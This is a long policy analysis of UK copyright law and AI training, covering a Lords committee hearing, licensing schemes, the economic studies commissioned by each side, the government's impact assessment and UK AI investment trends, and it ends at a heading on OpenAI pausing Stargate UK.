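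Ali named a company, Stability, but she didn't say that it had trained abroad because of British copyright law. The judgment suggests more ordinary reasons: the researchers were already in Germany, Amazon had the computers, and Stability said it wanted to give academics and non-profit groups access to them. Copyright may also have played a part, and Stability would have had a reason not to say so while Getty was suing it.

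Google has been blunter about UK copyright law in general, saying that it "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the British AI sector, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Copyright Law news*, an aggregator page. This complaint is about what other companies can build in Britain and doesn't explain why Google trains its models where it does. A developer's own comparison of what power, chips and licences would cost at a British site and a foreign one would be better evidence. Companies presumably make such comparisons but have little reason to publish them.

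## Could AI firms license the data instead, as the House of Lords committee proposed?

An AI company can legally train a model in Britain by paying for licences, and the Lords committee wanted this to become the norm. Its licensing-first approach would keep the requirement for permission and help a market in paid licences grow. Startup Coalition says startups have no hope of affording licences. Hardly anyone publishes prices, so nobody can check this claim directly, but it is possible to work out which startups would struggle most and why.

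### An hour with the peers

Baroness Keeley began the hearing of 9 December 2025 by asking the three lobbyists whether copyright holders should be paid for their work. None of them said yes to payment for training. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, CCIA's Matthew Sinclair replied that copyright was never meant to police learning. He accepted that there was room for licences when a model's output used copyrighted work or a dataset was distinctive. Vinous Ali of Startup Coalition said she didn't claim to be an expert in the intricacies of copyright, then described training as "permission to learn on a machine-level scale". techUK's Antony Walker called copyright fundamentally important, then discussed American law.

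The peers were unconvinced by the comparison with learning. Viscount Colville pointed out that a company can sell what its model has learned. Lord Knight said that human learning is usually paid for too, since somebody has bought the book or newspaper. Sinclair answered that paying for access was different from paying to learn, and that nobody on the panel would object if an exception excluded works that developers had obtained unlawfully. This was a significant concession, because Anthropic had taken many books from pirate libraries.

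Knight also asked whether software could trace a model's output back to its sources so that their owners could be paid. Sinclair didn't say whether it could, and instead repeated his point that owners can find infringing outputs themselves. That would help a songwriter whose lyrics a chatbot repeats, but not one whose lyrics only improved the chatbot's rhyming.

Keeley asked Sinclair three times what his "20% to 40%" was a percentage of. He said it was UK AI investment, and when she pressed him for a sum, he put it at £1 billion to £2 billion a year.

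The sharpest disagreement was over disclosure. Sinclair said that a duty to list every source would mean "the largest regulatory disclosure in history", and that the list would help people sabotage models by planting bad data. Colville said an earlier witness had told the committee that developers already keep such records, but Sinclair thought the witness was wrong. Walker asked how large rights holders had managed to agree prices in the United States, which has no disclosure requirement. A newspaper group, however, knows its archive is valuable and can afford to sue, while an illustrator may not know that anyone has copied her work. Walker accepted that smaller owners might not be able to reach such agreements. Sinclair, who had recommended the European idea of publishing a summary, conceded that the EU was "really struggling" to put it into practice.

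Not all the questions were hostile. Lord McNally worried that too many protections for the creative industries would hold Britain back. Ali did not take up his argument, saying that "we should be obsessed with our creative industries".

Knight then asked whether the argument about an exception was a distraction. Developers increasingly want better data, he said, and will have to buy it. Walker replied for the industry that blurry photographs can help teach a driverless car to interpret what it sees. Such photographs are useless to almost everyone else, and licensing enough of them would be very hard.

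That is a good argument for letting developers copy material of little value, but not textbooks or novels. It also fits Sinclair's claim that any one web page is worth "in effect, zero" to a large model. If he is right, a fair licence for that page should cost almost nothing, and the main expense is finding the owner and asking permission.

The witnesses said least about what a startup would pay. When Colville asked whether the government should help to create a market, Ali called it "a really difficult question". She said startups had approached small rights holders and heard nothing back because the owners were "holding out for deals with larger language models". She didn't name any startups or give a price. Walker said prices were still unsettled, and many creators couldn't tell whether their niche material was irrelevant or extremely valuable. He thought collective licensing, in which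 one body licenses many owners' works together, might bring them into the market.

### The committee's two futures

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) sets out a choice between two futures for the UK. In one, the country becomes a leading home for AI built on licensed work, and both the AI and creative industries do well. In the other, it drifts into "tacit acceptance of large-scale, unlicensed use" of creative work and depends on opaque foreign models, while a few American firms get most of the benefit.

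This is as much rhetoric as forecasting. It leaves out the outcome techUK wants, in which a copyright exception brings AI training to Britain and licensing grows alongside it. The committee considered that possibility but called it "a poor bet".

One reason was the lack of evidence that copyright holds British AI back. In the committee's earlier inquiry into growing technology firms, witnesses treated finance, computing power and skilled staff as bigger obstacles than data. When they asked for data, they mostly wanted public datasets and specialised collections, not everything on the web.

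Another reason was the size of the industry at risk. The committee compared the £124 billion that the creative industries added to the economy in 2023 with about £12 billion from AI in 2024. Ali had already told the peers that some 40% of the larger figure comes from IT and computing services, but the committee didn't adjust for this in its conclusions. Even without those services, the creative industries would be several times bigger than the AI sector. But an industry's size is weak evidence of how much of it a change in the law would put at risk.

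The committee's evidence of harm has a similar weakness. More than 58% of photographers in one survey said they had lost work to generative AI, and 86% of authors in another said it had reduced their earnings, but both figures came from organisations that represent them. Much of the competition from AI presumably comes from models trained in the United States, so keeping British law as it is won't stop it.

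The committee had a stronger case for rejecting the comparison between AI training and human learning. It cited the US Copyright Office, which had said the analogy "rests on a faulty premise" because people remember works imperfectly while developers make exact copies. The peers also argued that if existing exceptions already covered commercial training, the industry wouldn't need the new one it had requested.

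### Why the peers wanted licences

The case for licensing depends on owners being able to enforce their rights, and most currently can't. They don't know whether a developer has used their work. Even if they find out, suing is expensive, and British courts, unlike American ones, can't award a fixed sum for each work copied. Developers therefore have little reason to buy licences from most owners.

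The committee's main remedy was a legal duty on large developers to disclose what they train on, in more detail than the EU requires, with a regulator to enforce it. Smaller British firms would get lighter rules. The committee also asked ministers to say publicly that commercial developers in the UK should obtain licences, and to make a final decision within 12 months. It asked them to rule out an exception with an opt-out, which they have not done.

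techUK and Google had argued that an exception would actually lead to more licensing, because it would make clear when a developer needs a licence and would bring more training to Britain. The committee used their own evidence against them. techUK had said that deals were emerging for archives and for material behind paywalls, which a broad exception wouldn't cover in any case. Google's Roxanne Carter had said that developers shouldn't have to license what is freely available on the web. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that an exception would merely make official what many developers were already doing.

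This is a strong argument against option 2, the broad exception. It is weaker against option 3, under which developers would still need licences for any work whose owner had opted out. Carter said a market was developing for opted-out material, among other things. But an owner who can't opt out effectively, such as the composer whose choirs post their recordings online, would have nothing to sell.

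### Was techUK's reply fair?

techUK answered that the committee's recommendations would make Britain an "AI taker", would undermine its own wish for sovereign models, and rested on ignoring the rest of the world.

The first charge depends on Britain having a realistic chance of training the largest models. Ali had told the peers that building the next OpenAI in the UK was "an outside chance", and that the country was more likely to succeed with products built on such models. The committee largely agreed, and saw developers of specialised models as the best customers for British licences. On this view, Britain would buy its largest models from abroad whatever Parliament did, and the cost of licences would matter mainly to firms that adapt those models.

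The point about sovereign models is stronger. The committee cited the Swiss model Apertus and the American OLMo project as proof that a competitive model can be open about its training data. But a developer can publish its sources without having paid for them, so the examples don't show that anyone can build such a model entirely from licensed work. The peers said the government should ensure rights holders are paid when a sovereign model uses their work outside an existing exception, but they didn't say how much this might cost.

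Walker's complaint that the committee ignored other countries was only partly true of the hearing. Keeley did cut off answers about foreign law ("that is not our copyright framework"), but other peers asked about it. It was less true of the report, which compares the rules in five jurisdictions and recommends that ministers design disclosure duties so that British developers have little reason to move training abroad. techUK could have complained instead that the committee chose examples to suit its case, because the report gives Australia's refusal to create an exception its own box but Japan's decision to create one little more than a row in a table.

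### What a developer could buy in 2026

techUK and the peers did agree that the licensing market should be left to develop. Most of its deals so far have been between large companies. The research centre CREATe had counted 120 agreements worldwide by December 2025. Some deals follow a lawsuit. In June 2026 the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, as Tobitt reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026). Reema Selhi of DACS, which collects royalties for visual artists, told the peers that many of the publicised agreements were "content deals rather than copyright licences". They give a developer access to a company's files, and the artists don't necessarily get anything.

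A small British developer would probably do better with a collective licence. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses copying on behalf of publishers and authors, has sold one for commercial text and data mining since 2024. Since May 2025 it has also let companies' staff use published material in prompts to AI tools, with limits on how they use the results, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025). Neither arrangement is designed for training a generative model.

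The licence designed for this purpose has been slow to arrive. The CLA first promised it for the third quarter of 2025, then said it would come in 2026. In March 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services began asking publishers to opt in. Those that do would put their material in an online store built by the CLA, and AI companies would pay a fee to use it. The store is open to startups as well as large developers, but in March the CLA had only begun talking to AI companies (Tobitt, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, 2026). The law firm Wiggin notes that the scheme is voluntary and that publishers can still make their own deals.

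CLA's *AI solution* now advertises a licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering a question. It promises buyers some protection against claims but doesn't give a price. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the CLA's general counsel had told peers that the licence would cover only text, so it would not help a company that needs photographs.

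Publishers are also trying to agree on common terms. In February the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph announced a coalition called SPUR to write standards for AI licensing. SPUR doesn't sell licences or set prices. The New York Times was one of many new members in October, according to Tobitt's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026).

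Some of the newest licensing schemes cover material that AI systems look up, rather than material they train on. Microsoft's *Building toward a sustainable content economy for the agentic web* describes a marketplace where publishers set their terms and AI companies pay according to the value the material delivers. In November Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for material used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Payment by use suits a startup, which can pay little until it has customers, but a company that trains a model usually needs its data long before then.

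### The government's marketplace

The government plans to help through the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace for digitised cultural material. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) reported that 12 cultural organisations would take part in the trial, including the Natural History Museum, which hosts the team building the platform.

The Creative Content Exchange, a licensing platform, isn't much use to a startup yet. SXSW London's festival listing, *Creative Content Exchange*, calls the trial small and closed. In July 2026 a page of the same name from UKRI, the public research funder, still described the platform as under development and said it should support itself by 2030. The government has offered grants to help early suppliers join by May 2027 (*R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*). According to Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2026),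 a minister told the Lords in April that the government had not settled prices or terms, though she expected owners to set their own.

The British Copyright Council complained that a trial using only out-of-copyright works "falls dramatically short of the reality". Developers don't need a copyright licence for these works, though they may still pay a museum for good scans and accurate descriptions. The trial may show whether AI companies will pay for convenience, but not how to divide a fee between a publisher, a writer and a photographer.

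Lawyers at Pinsent Masons thought the exchange held promise in the long term. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained called it "a solution in search of a problem and a total waste of time". He feared that ministers would one day cite it as proof that they supported licensing while letting developers train on whatever they liked, though ministers have not done so so far.

### What 50,000 works might cost

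Ali told the peers that companies were signing licences for undisclosed sums and that startups had "absolutely no possibility of engaging with them". That may be true of OpenAI's deals with newspaper groups, but a startup rarely needs a whole newspaper archive.

Suppose a startup wants to build an AI tool for vets and needs 50,000 works to fine-tune it. If these are journal articles, 40 publishers might own them all. If they are photographs of skin conditions in dogs, they might have 20,000 owners. Suppose it takes 25 hours to agree terms with each publisher, or one hour to find and sign up each photograph owner, and the startup's time costs £50 an hour. All of these figures, including the fees in the table, are invented because no real price per work seems to be public.

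| Fee per work | Fees for 50,000 works | Total with 40 owners | Total with 20,000 owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | £50,000 | £100,000 | £1.05 million |
| £10 | £500,000 | £550,000 | £1.5 million |
| £100 | £5 million | £5.05 million | £6 million |

At £1 an article, the startup would pay about what it might pay one or two engineers for a year. At £100 an article, it would probably have to give up. If the articles had 20,000 owners, even the cheapest licences would cost more than £1 million, nearly all of it spent on finding the owners and asking their permission. A company that had to renew its licences every year would pay the fees again each time.

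Ali's claim is therefore plausible for expensive works and for works with many scattered owners, but much less plausible for cheap works from a few publishers. A collective licence would remove most of the cost of seeking permission, though not necessarily the fee. A startup that thought the fee unreasonable might be able to take it to the Copyright Tribunal, according to the official guidance *Licensing bodies and collecting societies*. This offers some protection against overcharging, but a tribunal case also takes time and money.

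The Anthropic settlement, at about $3,000 a title, is a poor guide to the price of a licence, though lobbyists on either side may use it as one. At that rate, 50,000 works would cost $150 million, which would bankrupt almost any startup. But Anthropic was paying to end a lawsuit over pirated books, under the threat of much larger damages, and the amount reflected that threat rather than a book's value as training data. A British startup that asks permission first faces no such threat. For a small, specialised collection that a developer can't get anywhere else, the settlement rate may even be too low, because the owner could ask a great deal.

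### Who would find an exception more useful?

Licensing favours large companies. They have more money and lawyers, and publishers are more willing to deal with them. techUK told the committee that one-to-one deals were "not scalable" and that small developers couldn't meet the demands of large content owners.

A licensing-first approach would also mainly burden the smaller companies that fine-tune models in the UK, since the largest developers can train abroad. The committee wanted its disclosure rules to apply to every model on the British market, which would narrow the difference in paperwork between large and small developers. But it recognised that UK copyright law can't cover training that happens entirely overseas.

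An exception would help the startup that needs photographs from 20,000 owners, because it would no longer have to find those owners. It would help the one that needs journal articles much less, because most articles are behind paywalls and an exception that requires lawful access wouldn't remove them. Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services, told Tobitt that there was a "trend towards almost a closed web" as publishers block unlicensed crawlers. West has a commercial interest in saying this because he sells licences, but Cloudflare's blocking service is also evidence of the trend. A large developer could pay for access, but a startup might be left mostly with material that nobody had tried to protect.

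Large companies would also benefit more from the free material, since they can afford the computers to process billions of pages. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, made a related objection to a narrower proposal to extend the research exception to all work before a product goes on sale. It told the peers that this would mainly benefit large developers, who could train without consent just when copyright owners had the most bargaining power.

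So an exception might reduce startups' disadvantage, but it wouldn't remove it. A collective licence with a published price would probably be more useful to a company that needs articles from a few publishers. A company that needs photographs can't expect such a licence from the CLA. In a DACS survey, 84% of artists said they would license their work for AI training if they were paid. But when DACS approached companies that make image generators, Selhi told the peers, many said they would wait and see what the government decided.

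## How much economic growth is said to depend on the choice?

Lobbyists for a copyright exception say the exception would help far more businesses than the ones that build AI. Their biggest number comes from Public First, the consultancy that Microsoft hired. Public First estimates that by 2035 AI could add £510 billion a year to UK GDP under the most permissive copyright rules, but only £290 billion under the most restrictive. The £220 billion difference is about the size of Scotland's economy.

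Another study for the industry produced an estimate of £1 billion to £2 billion, but it measured something else. The government declined to estimate the choice's economic effect.

### What the £510 billion measures

Public First's figures are for 2035 alone and cover what the whole economy would gain from using AI, not AI companies' revenue. O'Malley, who supports an exception, puts £510 billion at about 15% of GDP. That is optimistic but not absurd. The OECD, whose estimate the UK government uses, thinks AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth. If it did so every year for ten years, output would be roughly 4% to 14% higher.

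Public First had already produced a larger figure for the same client. Microsoft's *AI could boost UK GDP by £550 billion by 2035, research shows* described what the country could gain if it tried harder to adopt AI. It is unclear whether the £550 billion was also an annual figure.

For the copyright study, Public First compared four sets of rules:

- **A broad exception with no opt-out.** British businesses get new AI models as early as American ones, and as much data as possible. AI adds £510 billion.
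- **An exception with an opt-out under an industry code of practice.** Models arrive just as early, but businesses can use somewhat less data.
- **An exception with a legally binding opt-out and disclosure rules.** Models arrive when they do in the EU, and AI adds £60 billion less than under the broad exception.
- **Licences for all copyrighted content.** Models arrive later than in the EU, fine-tuning becomes difficult, and even everyday AI tools work less well. AI adds £290 billion.

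None of these scenarios matches current law. The licence-only scenario comes closest, because commercial developers in Britain already need permission to copy protected work. But Public First also assumes it would delay foreign models and hinder routine tasks, such as asking a chatbot to analyse a document. Ministers feared similar delays under option 1.

The £220 billion is therefore the gap between two policies that the government did not adopt. It isn't the cost of the March decision, and Public First has no separate scenario for estimating that cost.

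Public First recommended either of the first two scenarios. The code-of-practice version is close to what Microsoft, the client, had asked for in its *written evidence (AIC0012)*.

### From a copyright rule to GDP

Public First's calculation has roughly four steps:

1. Break each occupation into tasks and judge which ones AI could help with.
2. Work out what kind of AI each task needs. Some need only an ordinary chatbot, while others need a fine-tuned model or one that looks up outside material.
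3. Decide how far regulation, cost and legal uncertainty would hold back each kind of use under each scenario. In the most restrictive ones, allow for new features arriving late as well.
4. Add up the gains that are left across the economy.

Under the broad exception, an insurance claims handler might have a tool fine-tuned on published repair costs and legal commentary. Under the licence-only rules, her employer might instead give her a general assistant, perhaps a few months after her American counterpart got the same one, and she would save less time. Across many such workers, financial services would lose £23 billion of a possible £49 billion.

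Copyright comes in at the third step, where Public First built what it calls "stylised scenarios". The consultants largely assumed the size of the copyright effect. Their calculations are useful for showing what would follow for each industry if that assumption were right, but they can't show that it is right. Public First also writes that a quarter of AI's potential benefit could be lost "without a supportive policy environment". A quarter of £510 billion would be about £128 billion. Public First doesn't explain how this relates to the 43% loss in its headline.

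The accompanying survey of more than 1,000 businesses is better evidence, but of something narrower. In its general sample of 526 businesses, 47% said they did text and data mining (TDM), but Public First took care to count only the 19% with specialised tools as TDM users. Of the businesses that mined data, 74% called external data essential. That data could include market feeds and databases they already pay for, so the figure doesn't show how many need an exception.

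The survey also found that 77% of TDM users expected to become more competitive if Britain kept pace with the United States on access to new AI products and data, and on how well the products worked. Businesses could expect this whatever they thought of copyright, since few would expect to gain from getting worse products later.

### A year's investment

The "20% to 40%" that CCIA's Matthew Sinclair gave the Lords committee seems to be a rounding of 17% to 38% in Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025), which CCIA paid for. This study doesn't estimate GDP. It compares investment in 2025 with and without an exception, and the main calculation is short:

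1. Investors worldwide put about $235 billion into AI in 2024 and would put in $320 billion in 2025. Britain gets 2% of it.
2. About two-thirds of AI work relies on publicly available data that copyright may protect. Britain's share of the investment behind that work was therefore $3.2 billion in 2024.
3. With an exception, Britain keeps its 2% of a growing total, and the $3.2 billion becomes $4.3 billion.
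4. Without one, it stays at $3.2 billion or falls by 40% to $1.9 billion.

The shortfall is $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion, out of total British AI investment of $6.4 billion. Smaller losses in scientific research, legal and financial analysis, and healthcare bring the total loss to between £1 billion and £2 billion.

Even the lower figure depends on growth stopping altogether. Britain had no commercial exception in 2024 either, so it is unclear why the lack of one would stop growth in 2025. Europe Economics answers that investors may have been expecting an exception, and that a formal refusal would change their minds. That is possible. Ministers neither created nor formally refused an exception during 2025, so that year's actual investment is a useful but imperfect test of the forecast.

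The 40% fall comes from a JL Partners poll of 500 developers, investors and others who work in British AI. JL Partners asked them to imagine that TDM had no legal protection, so developers risked breaching copyright if they trained on public data. On average, they thought about 60% of the tasks involved in an AI investment would still take place in Britain. But commercial developers already had no such protection, so JL Partners was asking respondents to predict the effect of a law they were working under. Many of them would benefit from changing it.

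Europe Economics used the poll with some restraint, treating the 40% fall as its worst case and applying it only to investment that relies on TDM. It took no position on the opt-out. It assumed an effective exception was possible and estimated what that would be worth, so its figures aren't evidence for option 2 over option 3.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, produced another study on the industry's side, though it is unclear who paid for it. According to CCIA's *Oliver & Ohlbaum's attack on UK AI sector research* (2026), the study compares AI investment in the United States, which has fair use, with investment in Britain and the EU, which have tighter rules. It assumes that Britain has removed the other obstacles to investment, so its result is closer to what an exception might achieve if electricity, chips and skills were no longer a problem.

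The comparison also creates a problem for anyone who would settle for option 3, because it uses the EU, which already has an exception with an opt-out, as an example of a restrictive regime.

### "Fantasy economics"

The News Media Association, the Publishers Association and Publishers' Licensing Services commissioned the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to write a reply to all three studies, *Economic and policy review of three reports on copyright and AI*. The News Media Association's *Big Tech 'Fantasy Economics' Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law* (2026) announced the review on 10 March, eight days before the government's decision.

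Sinclair replied for CCIA the same day and defended all three studies. Public First and the Centre for British Progress don't appear to have published their own replies.

Oliver & Ohlbaum's broadest complaint is that the studies treat copyright as the main constraint on British AI and ignore skills, computing power, energy and land. Sinclair called this "flatly untrue". He wrote that the Centre had deliberately set the other constraints aside because the government had promised to deal with them. The other two studies started from existing activity, which already reflects factors such as the price of electricity.

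He is right that neither Public First nor Europe Economics thinks British AI would collapse without an exception. Public First still projects more than half of its gain under the harshest rules. His answer is less convincing on the losses they predict. Europe Economics attributes a whole year's lost growth to copyright, although expensive electricity could also slow growth.

The publishers also object that nobody counted the cost to the creative industries. Public First partly concedes this, saying it expects copyright owners would earn more from licences under tighter rules. It left out that income because it thought the gain was unlikely to make up for the lost GDP. Sinclair defends the studies by saying that each addressed a limited question and that the government should combine them with other evidence.

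That is a good defence of Europe Economics, which only estimated investment. Public First also recommended a policy and called an exception "in the best interests of the whole of the UK economy". It needed to account for those who would lose out before saying that. Sinclair also quotes the law professor Andres Guadamuz, who saw no substantive evidence that Japan's exception had harmed its creative sector. This is mildly reassuring, but Japan is one country, and its exception took effect only in 2019.

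The two sides disagree more about licensing. The News Media Association says the studies leave out a growing licensing market and assume without evidence that it can't expand. CCIA replies that every deal in the review involves at least one American organisation, and that American developers rely on fair use. It asks why there is so much licensing in the United States if permissive law destroys it.

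American developers may be paying for licences partly because they aren't sure they would win in court. A British statute that clearly allowed the copying would remove that reason, at least for material outside paywalls. The UK government expects a broad exception to weaken the incentive to license work that is freely available online.

Officials also counted about 14 major licensing deals in 2024 with content owners based in Britain. The licensees were four American AI companies. If an exception ended such deals, Britain would lose income from abroad, whereas a fee that one British company pays another stays within the country. But developers that train in America don't need a British exception, so creating one might not affect these deals much.

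Finally, Oliver & Ohlbaum says the studies don't demonstrate a market failure, meaning a reason why buyers and sellers left to themselves would get a poor result. In its Green Book, a guide to assessing public spending and regulation, the Treasury expects one before the government intervenes. Sinclair replied that the Green Book is for people preparing a complete assessment of a policy, not a test for every piece of evidence. He added that one of Oliver & Ohlbaum's own recent studies seemed to leave out regional effects, which the Green Book also recommends considering.

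He has a point about the Green Book. The government did identify some market failures itself, but most of them give little support to an exception. Copyright owners can't tell who has used their work, there are no agreed technical standards, and a few large developers have a lot of bargaining power. Disclosure rules or collective licences would address these problems more directly than an exception would. The government also accepted that tight control of copyright works can stop useful knowledge from spreading, which is the best market-failure argument for an exception.

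The publishers' announcement gives no estimate of what an exception would cost them. Sinclair complained that they should have paid for serious work on licensing instead of a "hit job". A figure from the publishers for lost licence income would have been helpful.

### What the government found

Officials had the same difficulty. The impact assessment doesn't put a monetary value on any of the four options or recommend one. It describes each option's likely effects on copyright owners, AI developers and businesses that use AI in two possible futures. In one, developers go on training abroad without paying for most public material. In the other, foreign court rulings or better blocking tools push them towards licences.

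| Option | Creative industries | AI developers | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | Licensing grows, with the biggest deals perhaps limited to large owners | A significant constraint on training general-purpose models, and perhaps on fine-tuning | Copyright probably holds back only a small proportion |
| 1: licences in all cases | Licence income could rise, unless developers withdraw | High costs, especially for small firms | Higher prices and fewer models, if developers withdraw |
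| 2: broad exception | Probably some loss of income and investment | The most helpful option, though other barriers remain | Use of AI may grow |
| 3: exception with an opt-out | Could gain or lose, depending on how well opt-outs work | Better than today, less helpful than option 2 | Use of AI may grow |

The judgement on option 0 is the best support the industry has from a source it didn't fund. Officials wrote that present law is "a significant constraint on competitive general-purpose model training in the UK", and knew of no leading model trained in a British data centre. UK-based companies' share of the world's notable models fell from around 11% in 2010–14 to around 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. Officials also said that energy costs and a shortage of computing power may help explain the decline.

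Officials were much less sure that copyright affects the use of AI, where they expect most of the economic benefit. They put that benefit at £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. Public First's worst-case loss is larger than that entire benefit, though its forecast looks five years further ahead. Officials quoted Public First's survey in several places but not its GDP figures. When they cited CCIA's poll on disclosure rules, they pointed out that most of CCIA's members want an exception.

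O'Malley relies on a serious warning that option 1 could "hold back economic growth across the whole economy", including the creative industries. But much of the feared damage would come from foreign developers refusing to comply with new rules on imported models, not from the need for licences, which British law already requires for most commercial training.

Officials gave the example of Meta, which held back a Llama model from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. They also noted that leading developers had not withdrawn their models in response to the EU's transparency rules. The Lords committee's licensing-first approach would carry less risk of developers withholding models, since it would not require foreign models to have licences, though its disclosure duties might still deter some developers.

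Officials couldn't do a full cost-benefit analysis, partly because licensing deals were unpublished, the number of opt-outs was unknown and American cases were still pending. These gaps had also made ministers wait. Officials also didn't know how much copyright hampers fine-tuning and smaller specialised models, or whether artificial training data might reduce the need for human-made work. Think tanks disagreed about the effect on the use of AI. The Centre for British Progress predicted that full licensing would badly harm it, while the Social Market Foundation expected it to "continue apace" whatever Britain did about copyright.

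Leaving copyright aside, officials thought the AI sector might contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030, depending on whether it grows by 10% or 40% a year. The effect of a copyright rule could easily be too small to distinguish within that range. The government has commissioned research on creative businesses and plans to ask AI firms how copyright affects their work. It would have to publish a fuller assessment alongside any legislation.

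### Half of £220 billion, or a tenth

Suppose Public First is right about how much AI could add to the economy and how far AI use would fall in its worst case, but wrong to attribute the whole fall to copyright. Some businesses might use less AI because they lack skilled staff, or get a model late because of data protection law. If the loss is proportional to the fall in use, the loss due to copyright is the total loss multiplied by copyright's share of the fall.

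| Share of the assumed effect due to copyright | Loss under licence-only rules | How much of the £220bn disappears | Loss under a binding opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | £220bn | None | £60bn |
| Half | £110bn | £110bn | £30bn |
| A tenth | £22bn | £198bn | £6bn |

All the losses are for 2035 and are relative to a broad exception. Nobody has measured the right share, and a tenth is only an illustration, but some evidence suggests it is well below 100%. In an Office for National Statistics survey, about 3% of firms said regulation was a barrier to using AI, and 37% of those named copyright, which is around 1% of all firms. In Public First's survey, 39% of businesses that use text and data mining named legal risks of some kind. These users make up 19% of businesses, so that is about 7% of the total, and some of them were presumably worried about laws other than copyright.

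These percentages don't translate directly into lost GDP, because one large bank contributes more to the economy than many corner shops and businesses can't report missing a product that nobody built. The percentages also reflect current law, while Public First's worst case assumes harsher rules. Still, 1% of firms, or even 7%, is hard to reconcile with a loss of 43% of everything AI might add to the economy.

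The share of the effect that is due to copyright also determines how much it matters that the estimate leaves out the creative industries. They contributed £146 billion in 2024, or about £84 billion without IT and software. If an exception were worth the full £220 billion a year, the gain would exceed the loss even if every creative business in the country closed, which nobody predicts. If only a tenth of the effect is due to copyright, an exception would be worth £22 billion, and losing about a quarter of the £84 billion would cancel the gain. Choosing a broad exception over a binding opt-out would then be worth £6 billion, which a fall of about 7% in the £84 billion would cancel.

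## Has AI investment left the UK?

Investors are still funding British AI startups, which raised $12.6 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in any previous full year. But two big data-centre projects ran into trouble in 2026, and the developers of the largest models train them abroad, as they did before the March decision.

Copyright law affects three kinds of investment differently. Buying shares in a startup involves no copying, so the law affects the investor only through the company's prospects. A data centre operator can fill the site with customers who only run finished models. A company that trains a large model in Britain has to copy protected works there, so only investment in training directly tests the industry's claim. Startup funding and data centre building can rise or fall sharply for reasons unrelated to copyright.

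### Where the City AM figures come from

Ali and Walker gave no sources for the figures in their City AM article. The money figures probably come from HSBC Innovation Banking and the data company Dealroom, which regularly publish totals for UK venture capital. Greenberg's *UK VC Investment Rebounds in 2025* gives their 2025 total as $23.6 billion, up 35% on 2024. A third of that is $7.9 billion, which fits the article's "around $8 billion" for AI.

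Most of the $8 billion seems to have arrived in the second half of the year. UKTN's *AI drives record share of UK venture capital investment* (2025) put the first-half total at $2.4 billion, and Dealroom has since raised its figure to $2.8 billion, which leaves more than $5 billion for the second half. By then, people close to the technology secretary had said that option 3 was only one possibility, so investors who followed the subject would have known that reform was in doubt.

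The claim about unicorns, private firms worth over $1 billion, is harder to trace. Tech.eu's *UK raises more H1 VC funding than Germany and France combined* (2025) made a similar comparison, but of funding. It reported that UK startups had raised more than $8 billion in six months, against $4.4 billion in Germany and $3.2 billion in France. Ali and Walker may be right about unicorns too, but the count depends heavily on the definition. Dealroom counts 217 in Britain because it includes companies that have since been sold or floated for at least $1 billion. The Hurun UK Unicorn Index, which includes only companies that are still private, lists 70.

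Copyright law stayed the same throughout the boom, so it did not prevent it. But some founders whose ideas depended on copyrighted material may have given up or set up their companies in California because of it, and counts of British funding rounds would not include them.

### $12.6 billion in six months

The rise in 2026 was very steep. The figures in this table come from Dealroom's *UK Innovation Update H1 2026* (2026) or are calculated from it.

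| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by all UK startups | $8.4bn | $17bn |
| Raised by AI startups | $2.8bn | $12.6bn |
| AI share of the total | 33% | 74% |
| Number of AI rounds | 303 | 297 |
| AI rounds of $100m or more | 6, worth $1.4bn | 19, worth $10bn |

Four companies account for half of the $12.6 billion: the AI drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs ($2.1 billion), the data-centre company Nscale ($2 billion), the self-driving company Wayve ($1.2 billion) and the new research lab Ineffable Intelligence ($1.1 billion). In rounds of less than $100 million, AI startups raised about $2.6 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier.

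The number of smaller AI rounds fell from 297 to 278. Startup Coalition says copyright hurts small companies most, so these rounds are a better test of its claim than the total. But they give the claim little support, since a 6% fall could have many causes. Adam Workman of Oxford University Innovation told Dealroom that investors were concentrating their money in fewer companies.

Dealroom's half-yearly figures don separate the weeks before the March decision from the months after it, but Dealroom dates the largest rounds. Ineffable Intelligence raised its money in April and Isomorphic Labs in May, so at least $3.2 billion arrived after ministers had dropped option 3. Rounds of this size usually take months to negotiate, so the investors may have decided before then.

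American investors supplied 63% of the capital in rounds of $250 million or more. They could have backed companies at home, where developers can rely on fair use, so British copyright law evidently didn't put them off these deals. But a company that discovers drugs or develops self-driving technology probably has little need for novels or newspaper archives. A supporter of techUK could argue that British law pushes investors towards this kind of company, and Dealroom's totals aren't enough to tell whether that is true. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and raised $500 million in February, is closer to the creative industries.

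The valuations of British AI companies also rose. Hurun's July index listed nine British AI unicorns with a combined value of more than £40 billion, over three times the figure a year earlier (Koopman, 2026, *Nscale and ElevenLabs power £41bn AI boom as Britain cements unicorn crown*). Nscale, at £11.3 billion, and ElevenLabs, at £8.5 billion, made up nearly half of the total.

A company's valuation is roughly its latest share price multiplied by its number of shares. It can change quickly, and it doesn't measure how much money has been invested in Britain. By October Nscale was reportedly hoping for a valuation of up to $30 billion when it listed in New York, while some investors wanted one between $16 billion and $19 billion. The Hurun report raised the separate concern that successful British startups don't stay independent and list their shares. Only two British unicorns went public during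 the year, compared with 35 in the United States.

### OpenAI pauses Stargate UK

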